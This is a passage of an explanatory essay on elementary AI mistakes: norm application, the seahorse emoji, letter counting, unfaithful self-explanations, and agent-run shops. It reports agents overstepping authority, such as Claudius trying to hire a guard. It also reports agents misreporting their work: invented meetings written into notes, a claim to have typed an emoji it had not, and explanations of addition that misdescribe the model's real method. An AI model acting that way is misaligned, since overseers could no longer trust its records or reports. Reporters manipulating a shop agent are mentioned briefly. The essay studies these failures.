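A model that predicts norms well can still break them in conversation, because the tasks differ. A prediction prompt describes a behaviour and a situation, and the model estimates how people would judge them. A model playing the taxi driver's passenger only has to reply. The driver doesn't mention etiquette, so the model has to recognise that a rule applies before it can use it. The rule also depends on who offered what and how many times, whereas the acceptability of eating on a bus depends little on what anyone said a moment earlier. Finally, a model's habit of thanking people affects the reply it writes, but not a number it gives on a scale.

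Nobody has tested the same models on both knowing and applying the same Persian customs. The closest test is DivanBench, on which seven small models averaged 76.7% on factual questions about Persian culture and 55.4% on questions that required applying customs to a situation. But these were different questions, and the second set may have been harder. Sakhaeirad and colleagues give no human scores that would show whether it was.

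*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) did use the same situations for both tasks. Its benchmark has 9,261 situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a present, which the host should put aside and open later. Given the country and two options, three models picked the right behaviour 75.6% to 87.3% of the time. When they wrote their own advice, it was right 58.2% to 74.5% of the time.

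The gap looks like knowledge going unused, but guessing can explain most of it. A model that knows the answer in a share k of cases and guesses between the two options in the rest will be right in

k + (1 − k)/2

of them. For Qwen-3.5-27B, which chose correctly 87.3% of the time, k is 74.6%. Its own advice was right 74.5% of the time. For Gemma-3-12B the figures are 67.4% and 63.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B did better in its own words than this calculation predicts.

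A second experiment gives better evidence. Arif and colleagues took the cases that a model had got right from the country's name alone and added a false statement about the custom to the prompt, for example that Indonesians open presents immediately. Llama then kept to the right behaviour in only 25.5% of these cases and Gemma in 17.6%. When the researchers stopped the rest of the model from reading the false statement, the figures rose to 88.9% and 85.7%, which is unsurprising because this is close to deleting the statement. A more informative result came from blocking the statement in just four of Llama's 32 layers, which restored the right answer in 66.0% of cases. The model usually answered from its own knowledge even though it could still read the statement in the other layers.

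Something in the prompt can therefore keep a model from applying a custom it has learned. The driver's offer may have a similar effect, since its literal meaning invites thanks. This is only an analogy, because the driver makes no false claim about Iranian customs.

In the same study, Arif and colleagues looked for an internal warning. They measured how each model's internal state differed between true and false statements about a named country, and checked whether this difference predicted which false statements the model would resist. The prediction scored 0.575 for Llama and Gemma and 0.731 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama and Gemma barely registered a conflict in a form that affected their answers. Training on examples that corrected false statements made the signal much clearer and raised correct advice in such cases to between 85% and 93%, even for countries left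 out of the training. Nobody has looked for a comparable signal when a model accepts an offer too soon.

Another remedy is to write down the relevant norm before composing a reply. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, had one model list the norms that applied to a question and a second, smaller model answer it. On a set of culture-related questions, the smaller model mentioned a relevant norm in 52.4% of its answers when working alone, 57.6% when it reasoned first, and 72.7% when given a list from the larger model, which had no special training for the task. Much of the gain probably came from what the larger model knew. The measure also counts answers that mention a norm without following it, such as a passenger's reply that explains taarof to the driver but doesn't offer to pay.

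Iranians learn taarof over years, largely from other people's reactions. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn invented norms this way. A new model joined a group of models that followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing "brimble" for "because". Whenever it broke the rule, the others answered only "No response." The newcomer mostly failed to learn the rule when it had only a record of its last ten discussions, even when the newcomer was Claude Sonnet. It did much better when instructed to look for a norm and edit its messages to fit. But it then also copied meaningless habits that the group did not enforce, even when copying them carried a penalty.

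## The seahorse emoji and miscounted letters: what models know about their own words

Models can also be wrong about the text they write. Unicode, the standard that numbers characters so that computers can exchange text, has emoji for a tropical fish, a dolphin and a horse, but none for a seahorse. When people asked ChatGPT in September 2025 whether a seahorse emoji existed, it often answered yes, printed another animal, said it was the wrong one, and tried again.

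Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* collects several of these replies. In one, GPT-5 printed "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER" followed by a unicorn. Claude Sonnet 4 printed a unicorn and then a wave, corrected itself both times, and still answered that the seahorse emoji existed. Google Search's AI Mode correctly answered that it did not. According to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, Gemini and Meta AI also answered correctly, and ChatGPT eventually did too. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* records a similar reply about a dragonfly emoji, which does not exist either.

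Tangermann blames the models' eagerness to please. That might explain the first "yes", but it doesn't explain the corrections, because if the aim were only to please the user, a model could have printed a fish and stopped.

### An emoji that people remember too

Many people are sure they have seen a seahorse emoji, and describe it as small, with a curled tail and usually facing left. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) calls this a Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. Unicode turned down a proposal for a seahorse in 2018, and the early Japanese phone sets of 1997 and 1999 did not include one.

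Sephton (2026) reported in *Long time no sea*, published on 17 July, that an old Japanese word processor did include a seahorse among its built-in pictures. Emojipedia identifies the machine as a Toshiba Rupo from 1988, whose manual already calls the pictures "emoji". The seahorse takes the dragon's place among the animals of the zodiac, and its Japanese name means roughly "the dragon's lost child". Emojipedia doubts that this explains why people remember a seahorse emoji, because few of them can have used such an obscure machine.

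People also wrongly believe that a seahorse emoji exists. The blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes the AI researcher Theia Vogel, who suggested two possible reasons why models make the same mistake. They may have learned the belief from people who hold it, or they may have formed it independently, because Unicode has so many other sea animals that a seahorse seems likely. Before the question became famous, few people had any reason to write that the emoji did not exist.

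Someone who tries to send a seahorse emoji scrolls through the keyboard and doesn't find one. A chatbot without a search tool has no list to check, so it gets that information only by trying to write the emoji.

### From "seahorse" and "emoji" to a fish

Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* traces the discovery to a post by Vogel on the social network X. In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), Vogel then looked for the cause inside Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download and inspect.

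At each position in a text, a language model keeps a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that the list starts as the embedding, the numbers that stand for the token at that position, and that each layer of the network then adds to it. After the last layer, the output step compares the finished list h with a list uᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a score, and the scores give probabilities:

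zᵢ = uᵢ · h

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The product uᵢ · h tends to be large when the two lists point in similar directions. Before a model writes a fish emoji, h combines something like "fish" with something like "emoji", and the fish emoji gets the highest score. When the model tries to write a seahorse emoji, h can combine "seahorse" and "emoji" in the same way, but no symbol matches the combination. The output step still has to produce a token, so the model writes a near match, such as a fish or a horse.

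The model then continues the text with that symbol in it. A fish does not fit after "the seahorse emoji is", so the model is likely to correct itself. The earlier "yes" is also still in the text, so the model is then likely to try again. Training may have strengthened this pattern. *Reverse Engineering a Phase Change in GPT's Training Data*, an essay listed in the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, uses the seahorse emoji to argue that developers now train models on more text in which someone reasons aloud.

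The formula also shows why the model has no signal that it is about to write the wrong symbol. Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the best token scores 12 and the next 8, the first is about 55 times as likely as the second. With scores of 6 and 2, the ratio is the same, although both tokens match h much less well. A poor match can therefore get a high probability if every other token matches even worse.

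### What Vogel measured and what she inferred

Anyone can check what the models wrote, but Vogel also measured what was happening between Llama's layers, using a method called the logit lens. It sends the list of numbers from an intermediate layer straight to the output step, which shows the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. In the later layers, these readings combined "sea" and "horse" with parts of emoji.

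The claim that these readings add up to a single idea of a seahorse emoji is an inference, because the lens can display only tokens that exist, not the missing symbol itself. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, also warns that the numbers in intermediate layers are not quite in the form the last layer expects, which can distort the readings. A more direct test would be to weaken the "sea" part inside the model and see whether it produced an ordinary horse more often.

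Applying the explanation to GPT-5 and Claude requires another inference, because only their developers can examine their parameters. The inference is reasonable because these models also have to choose from a fixed vocabulary and made the same kind of mistake.

Spicker (2026) goes further in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, arguing that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its vocabulary is incomplete, so more factual training would not help. He compares the model to a translator who replaces an untranslatable word with the nearest English one without telling the reader. He thinks models need a way to look up what they can write.

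The comparison fits the models' choice of a fish, which their vocabulary explains, but the mistake starts earlier, when they answer "yes". The models were wrong about whether Unicode includes a seahorse. They had every token they needed to write "There is no seahorse emoji", as Google's AI Mode did. If the emoji existed, the lack of a single token for it would not have stopped them from printing it. Computers store a typical animal emoji as four bytes, and many models write it as two or more tokens, the first of which can be the start of dozens of different animals.

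Spicker also discusses the opposite mistake. Reddit users reported that models denied that "ununderstandable" was a word, although it follows the same rule as "unbelievable". He could not verify all the reports. If they are right, models sometimes reject a word because it is rare, as well as accepting a symbol because it is plausible, so their answers about whether a word or symbol exists are not reliable.

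### Letters inside tokens

Models have trouble with letters for a related reason. To build a vocabulary, developers usually run a program that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so frequent strings end up as single tokens. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, "strawberry" is three tokens at the start of a text ("st", "raw" and "berry") but a single token after a space.

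The model does not receive the letters in these tokens. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives the example of "apple", which enters the model as one list of numbers with no direct record of a, p, p, l and e. A person can count the r's in "strawberry" by looking at the word, but a model has to recall the spelling from training data such as dictionaries, corrected typos and words spelled out with hyphens.

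To answer with a number straight away, the model has to recall the letters of every token and add up the r's (none in "st", one in "raw" and two in "berry") before it writes anything. If it writes "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" first, it can recall one letter at a time. Each letter usually becomes its own token, so the model can then count the r's one by one from the text.

People also read in units larger than letters. In 1976 the psychologist Alice Healy reported that readers asked to mark every t in a passage missed the one in "the" unusually often. But readers can look at the letters again, which a model can't do until it has spelled the word out.

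*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of tokens on eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. One task was to count the characters in a string. Half the strings were English words and half were random letters, with the same distribution of lengths. Over all the tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons between words and random strings showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. They should have been harder if unfamiliarity were the main problem.

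Larni and colleagues attribute this mostly to how text is split into tokens. In their test, English tokens averaged 3.2 characters and tokens from random strings averaged 1.9, so fewer characters were hidden inside each token of a random string.

They also report how accuracy changed with the number of tokens in an English word, when the models had no worked examples to follow.

| Tokens in the word | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
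|---|---|---|
| One | 97.7% | 100% |
| Six or more | 46.2% | 75% |

This is weaker evidence for the same explanation than the comparison between English and random strings of equal length. Words with more tokens are also longer, and the letters in a long word are harder to count whatever its tokens are. The models did best on one-token words, whose letters are completely hidden from them, so they must have learned the lengths of common words.

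Tokens are also only part of the problem in counting a particular letter, because a model can recall the spelling correctly and still lose count. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred, and less on how the word divided into tokens.

Some models hardly count letters at all. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested several small, older models and found their accuracy close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", which is usually right for ordinary words, since most letters in a word occur only once, but wrong for the r's in "strawberry". The study attributes the failure to later layers suppressing information about characters that earlier layers had encoded, which would mean the models had some of the information they needed but did not use it.

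*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) argues that such failures matter outside trick questions, because text-based maps and tables also require a model to track individual characters. A model can avoid the problem by writing a one-line program to count the characters, if it recognises that it needs one.

### How Claude adds and how it explains adding

Users often ask a model why it made a mistake. After printing the unicorn and the wave, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it did not display emoji reliably. That was wrong, because both symbols had displayed correctly and it had named them in its corrections. This is a common explanation for a wrong symbol, since many people complain online about emoji that fail to display.

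*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) compares a model's explanation with its actual method. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out the last digit from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

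When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers found no such carrying in the process they had traced. Claude had learned to add by predicting the results of sums and to explain addition by predicting explanations that people had written, and nothing in this training required its explanations to match its method.

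Other models also add in ways that schools don't teach. *Algorithms in a real LLM* repeated an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which represents numbers partly as positions on six circles, much as a clock represents hours. When the experimenters turned these positions to represent a different sum, the model's answer changed to that sum 60% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. The same change, derived only from addition problems, also shifted its answers about days of the week to the intended day 55% of the time. Because the experiment altered the model's internal state and changed its answers, it is better evidence of how the model adds than any explanation the model could give.

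The schoolbook explanation is hard to recognize as wrong because it describes a correct way to add. It would help a child learn addition but mislead an engineer trying to find out why the model sometimes adds incorrectly.

A model's account of its own mistake may be true only by coincidence. If someone asks a model why it miscounted the r's in "strawberry", it will probably mention tokens, because many articles give that explanation. Tokens do make counting harder, but the model might have recalled the spelling correctly and then lost count. To find out, the person would have to ask it to spell the word or examine its internal state.

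People also give explanations of this kind. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general ideas about why anyone would behave that way.

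Some evidence suggests that models can detect things about their own internal state. In later experiments, Vogel and her co-workers added the pattern for a concept to the internal state of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it read the first part of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether it detected a planted thought. The probability that it would answer "yes" rose.

A sceptic objected that the added pattern might only have confused the model and made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Vogel replied that this did happen when the pattern was extremely strong, but that at the strength they used, the answers to unrelated questions hardly changed. The effect was also about half as large when the instructions wrongly described where the pattern had been added, which is hard to explain by confusion alone.

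The ability to detect a planted concept may not be common to all models. Anthropic reported something similar in Claude, but *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* did not find it in Llama under a stricter criterion. Its author suspects that Anthropic's post-training explains the difference, though the failed replication can't establish this. Even a model that can detect a planted concept may be unable to describe how it adds two numbers, since it would have to follow several steps that run at the same time.

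### What newer models do

Many newer models answer the seahorse question correctly. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, five models, including GPT-5.4, answered no, and one, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, quoted Emojipedia. When heise asked Gemini and Meta AI in 2025, both mentioned the blog post about the problem. These models had read or looked up the answer, so they did not have to work out what they could write.

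Rewording the question can bring the mistake back. *Seahorse*, a page by the testing company Artificial Analysis, collects replies to "Show me a seahorse emoji". Of three replies there, two are explanations that no such emoji exists, and the third is a question about whether the user means the Unicode seahorse, with an offer to insert it.

Opper's *type the seahorse emoji and then answer yes if you did it* tested whether models check what they have written. GPT-5 Mini answered no. GPT-5 Nano answered yes after writing the character code for an arrow. In one of its two tests, GPT-5 answered no. In the other, it printed a unicorn and reported that it had typed the seahorse. The unicorn was already in the text by then, so a model can fail to notice a mistake even when it can read it.

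When a model reasons before answering, it can do the searching in its reasoning instead of in the reply. In one run of Seahorse Bench, which tests many models on the question several times, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b looped in its reasoning, proposing the dolphin, rejecting it and proposing it again. A model that stops in time can give the user a clean answer, but it still finds the mistake only after writing it down.

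None of these tests shows whether the models have learned a general limit or only the answer to one famous question. A test that could tell would ask about other animals that seem likely to have an emoji but don't, such as the dragonfly, and mix in rarely used real emoji so that a model could not pass by always answering no.

The evidence of a general improvement is better for letters. A model can memorise that "strawberry" has three r's, but it can't have memorised the lengths of hundreds of random strings. Given four worked examples in the prompt, larger Qwen3.5 models were more accurate at counting the characters in such strings and in English words. Accuracy was 69.8% with 2 billion parameters, 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion.

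Reasoning does not help with every task of this kind. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning, but 88.6% with it. No model did well when Larni and colleagues asked for the text between two numbered character positions in a document of several hundred words, and the best scored 6.75%. A person would have to count up to several thousand characters to do this, and would probably make mistakes too.

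## Shops run by language models: elementary mistakes over weeks of work

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. People can ignore a foolish answer in a chat, but an agent may place a foolish order with a supplier before anyone reads it. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has let agents run real shops. Some of the agents' mistakes were as obvious as walking to the car wash to wash a car, and a few went on for months.

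### A refrigerator in Anthropic's office

The first shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius. It could search the web, set prices, write emails to wholesalers, ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves, and chat with customers on Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to the part of the instructions quoted in *Project Vend* (Willison, 2025), Claudius was the owner, had to generate profits, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

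The customers were Anthropic employees. One of them jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a heavy block of metal, and others wanted one too. Anthropic reports that Claudius quoted prices without research and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. Its purchase of a large batch of cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a refrigerator where employees could take it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

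Claudius offered employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. This lowered the price for nearly everyone, so the shop could make money on a discounted item only if the list price was more than 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times what the item cost. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

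Claudius did some harder things well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for sensitive items. It understood the problem with the discount once someone described it, so it had the knowledge it needed, but it acted on that knowledge only briefly. Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

These customers were unusually difficult, because many of them tried to make Claudius misbehave. That explains some of the discounts and gifts, but not how Claudius responded when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

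### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius mentioned a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs. Nobody named Sarah worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight it wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

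The next morning, Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It eventually noticed that the date was 1 April. In its notes from that day, it described a meeting, which never took place, where security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave the employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

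If someone asks a Claude model in a new conversation whether it can wear a blazer, it will almost certainly answer that it can't. Claudius had the same information about itself but did not use it. One possible reason is that its messages had already described a shopkeeper who signed a contract in person, which made a delivery in a blazer a likely continuation. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode, but mentions that parts of the setup were misleading, since Claudius's instructions described email when it was communicating through Slack.

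A reader can follow this failure of self-knowledge almost hour by hour in the messages and notes. But the notes are unreliable as an explanation, much like Claude's schoolbook account of how it adds. Anyone who had read only the notes would have believed that the meeting took place, and Claudius itself relied on them for whatever no longer fit in its context window.

### Newer models, better tools and a manager

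Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop. The shop expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped having weeks in which it lost money.

Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the models, the software and the instructions over the same months, so nobody can calculate how much each contributed. But some improvements have an obvious cause. The inventory system now always displayed what each item had cost, so Claudius could avoid selling at a loss without remembering the purchase price. New payment links let it charge customers before it ordered anything. The instructions also made it research the price and delivery time of a new product before it replied to the customer. Prices and waiting times rose, but both became more realistic. Anthropic considers this procedure one of the most helpful changes. Even tungsten cubes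 sometimes sold at a profit, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them itself.

Adding a manager helped less. The manager was another agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. However, Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also issued three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

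Both agents ran on the same model, so they had many of the same blind spots. Suppose a shopkeeper makes a bad decision 10% of the time, and a manager checking those decisions errs at the same rate. If their mistakes are independent, bad decisions get through only 1% of the time. If the manager misses whatever the shopkeeper misses, the figure stays close to 10%. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, which may explain some of the fall in discounts.

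The agents remained naive about unusual requests. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash offered 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Another employee told the agents that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would have known about that law either, so this is a poor example of an elementary mistake.

When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius asked which items, so that it could message the thieves and demand payment. Nobody knew who the thieves were, so there was no one to message. Claudius then tried to hire the employee who had reported the thefts as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. In another case, an employee persuaded it without any evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular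 name for the manager agent. Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff called Mihir was the shop's real chief executive.

A checklist prevents mistakes that somebody has foreseen. Every order has a price and a delivery time, so a rule can cover them, but nobody would think to write a rule against messaging unidentified thieves. Those cases depend on the model's judgement, and the newer models still got some of them wrong. To separate the effect of the new tools from that of the new model, Anthropic would have to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools, which it has not reported doing.

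Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the setups from both phases. The reporters got the agent to give away a PlayStation and order a live fish, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. They were looking for ways to get things for free, so their results are evidence of how easily people can manipulate the agent, not of how it would do in an ordinary week.

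### Andon Market

On 10 April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop on Union Street in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most customers had no reason to trick Luna. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna a debit card and $100,000 to make a profit with. Luna found painters, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose the stock. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

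The shop soon had many candles, two copies of a Connect Four imitation and four copies of a book about mushrooms. A New York Times report, reprinted in The Star as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, describes how Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Luna also mixed up the work schedule so badly that the shop had to close for three days. Another time, it cancelled the staffing for a busy weekend, then reversed the decision after discussing it with the workers.

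Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes this to a system error. It is therefore unclear whether Luna overlooked where the person lived or a tool supplied the wrong country.

About two weeks after opening, the shop had lost $13,000. Luna still wrote to the New York Times that its mix of technology and warmth was "resonating". According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Agents are often overconfident during long tasks, as a later section describes.

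Luna calculated that the shop had to make about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, and an eight-hour shift by the best-paid worker costs $192, at $24 an hour. If the estimate was meant to include both, it left about $58 a day for two other workers, the stock and everything else.

By August the shop had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some at short notice that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. When a worker who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send the money through Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. Claudius, which ran on an older model, had made a similar mistake a year earlier.

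The same month, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months before and then lost track of it. Luna recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thought a human manager would have acted much sooner.

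As with the car wash, a pointed question was enough to make the model use information it already had, but Andon Labs had to know which question to ask. Stan writes that in the months before, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, while Entrepreneur reports that it responded to lateness only with some version of "no worries".

Accounts of the shop's finances also differ. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quoted an SFGate reporter who found that $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, which implies a loss of $40,000, less than the loss reported a month earlier. One figure may include costs that the other leaves out, such as rent, but neither account explains the difference. In both accounts the shop was losing money, as many new shops do under human owners.

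### Eggs without a stove

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by Google's Gemini under the name Mona. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers, but had more trouble with the food. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff explained that they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling.

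Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that old orders had dropped out of the context window, so Mona had no record of what it had already bought.

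A limited memory could explain the repeated orders of napkins, but it explains the eggs less well, since a manager who remembers every order still needs to consider how the kitchen will cook the eggs. Mona missed another hidden requirement in the second suggestion.

The Associated Press (2026) reported that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of about $21,000. Part of the money had gone on setting up, so the early losses did not establish that Mona ran the café badly. The later figures are harder to excuse. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days in its record. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

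### How small mistakes accumulate

A post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, puts its workload at dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Suppose an agent makes 30 decisions a day and 99% of them are right. It then makes 0.3 mistakes a day, or about two a week. The number of uncorrected mistakes at any time is, on average,

N = m × t,

where m is the number of new mistakes per day and t is the average number of days until someone corrects one. If someone corrects each mistake after two days, N is 0.6. If it takes 60 days, N is 18, although the agent is just as accurate as before. In long unsupervised work, therefore, noticing mistakes matters as much as avoiding them.

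The formula is too optimistic because it treats mistakes as independent, when one mistake can lead to the next. Luna ordered too many toilet seat covers, then lost track of what they were for and mistook the 1,000 covers in the inventory for stock to sell. An agent that forgets it has ordered napkins orders them again. If an agent records an invented meeting in its notes, it later reads about the meeting as part of its own past.

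The people who noticed mistakes in these shops often had little reason to complain. Customers got tungsten cubes below cost, and workers got every day off they asked for. In a chat, by contrast, the person who laughs at a wrong answer also stops it from doing harm. The staff in Stockholm laughed at Mona's strangest purchases and put them on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", but someone still had to tell Mona about each problem.

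Correcting the agent once may not be enough either. Claudius brought back the discounts within days. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Slashdot, Luna repeatedly mistakes a fixed electrical cover in Andon Market's floor for a loose coaster in photographs and asks a worker to remove it. A human manager would be embarrassed the first time and remember. For an agent, a correction lasts only if it is recorded somewhere the agent will look again, such as its notes, its instructions or the inventory system. Luna had an attendance policy in its memory, but the policy had no effect until someone told Luna to look there.

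According to the post in Luna's name, Luna requests help from "the Board" when a tool breaks, when it lacks an ability or when it is uncertain about strategy. Luna can therefore get help only with problems it identifies. For example, it has no reason to request help with selling toilet seat covers in a boutique if it doesn't identify them as odd stock.

### The missing human shopkeeper

Nobody has given a human manager the same shop, budget and customers, so we can't tell from a loss how much worse an agent is than a person. The location or the idea for the shop may be to blame. The workers' help also makes the agent look more capable than it is, because it hides the agent's mistakes. One clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

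The best-known stories also come from a handful of sites, mostly through Andon Labs or journalists who visited because the shops were strange, and ordinary orders don't make the news. Andon Labs is paid by AI developers to test models, and it benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except as marketing for the company. The stories are therefore a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen, though incidents like the toilet seat covers were real.

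The closest thing to a control comes from a simulation, *AutoVend* (2026), which had five agents manage 20 vending sites for 180 simulated days, with shared stock and delivery delays. Four of the five did worse than a simple program that managed inventory by fixed rules. The program could not have hired a barista or found a Dutch chocolate milk, but it applied its rules consistently throughout. Comparing agents with this program is also a stricter test than profit, since an agent can make money and still do worse than the fixed rules.

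The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer trial, a vending business in the New York office of the AI company Reflection. The company's model, Beam, handles its own stock and deliveries, but it has spending caps and a person must approve its bank transfers. Earlier reports left out the help that models received, but Reflection will record the number and type of human interventions along with the business's net worth. This record would show whether Beam made a profit alone or depended on employees' help.

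## Unfamiliar names: how a model comes to answer instead of saying it does not know

An agent that asks for help only when it identifies a problem needs some internal signal that the problem exists. Researchers have looked for such signals mainly in questions about names, because they can ask the same question about a famous person and about someone the model has no facts about. If a user asks which sport each person plays, a good model answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan and declines to answer for Michael Batkin, a name that researchers at Anthropic used for an unknown person.

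### Declining as the default

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose method of addition Anthropic traced, gave both of these replies in a chat. It did worse outside a chat, when the researchers gave it only the opening of a sentence, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "pickleball". In training data, the name of a sport nearly always follows "plays the sport of", so even a random sport is a better prediction than an admission of ignorance.

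The refusal in the chat therefore comes from post-training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that the model declines by default and answers when something marks a name as known. Parts of the model that push towards "I can't answer" seem to be active in every chat, and any name activates further parts that strengthen them. Jordan's name also activates parts that respond to well-known people and topics. These suppress the push to decline, so the model can write "basketball". Batkin's name activates nothing that would suppress it, so the model apologises.

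To test this explanation, the researchers changed the model's internal state while it was answering. When they turned up the "known answer" parts, the model named a sport for Batkin, often chess. When they turned the same parts down, it sometimes replied to the question about Jordan with a word such as "Hypothetical". Other results fit the explanation less well. Turning up the "unknown name" parts was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be much larger than the activity they had measured in the original answers. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

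The mechanism can also fail without anyone interfering. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It was a reasonable guess, since Karpathy works on the same subject. Some of the "known answer" parts were active, though less than they had been for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined without any suppression.

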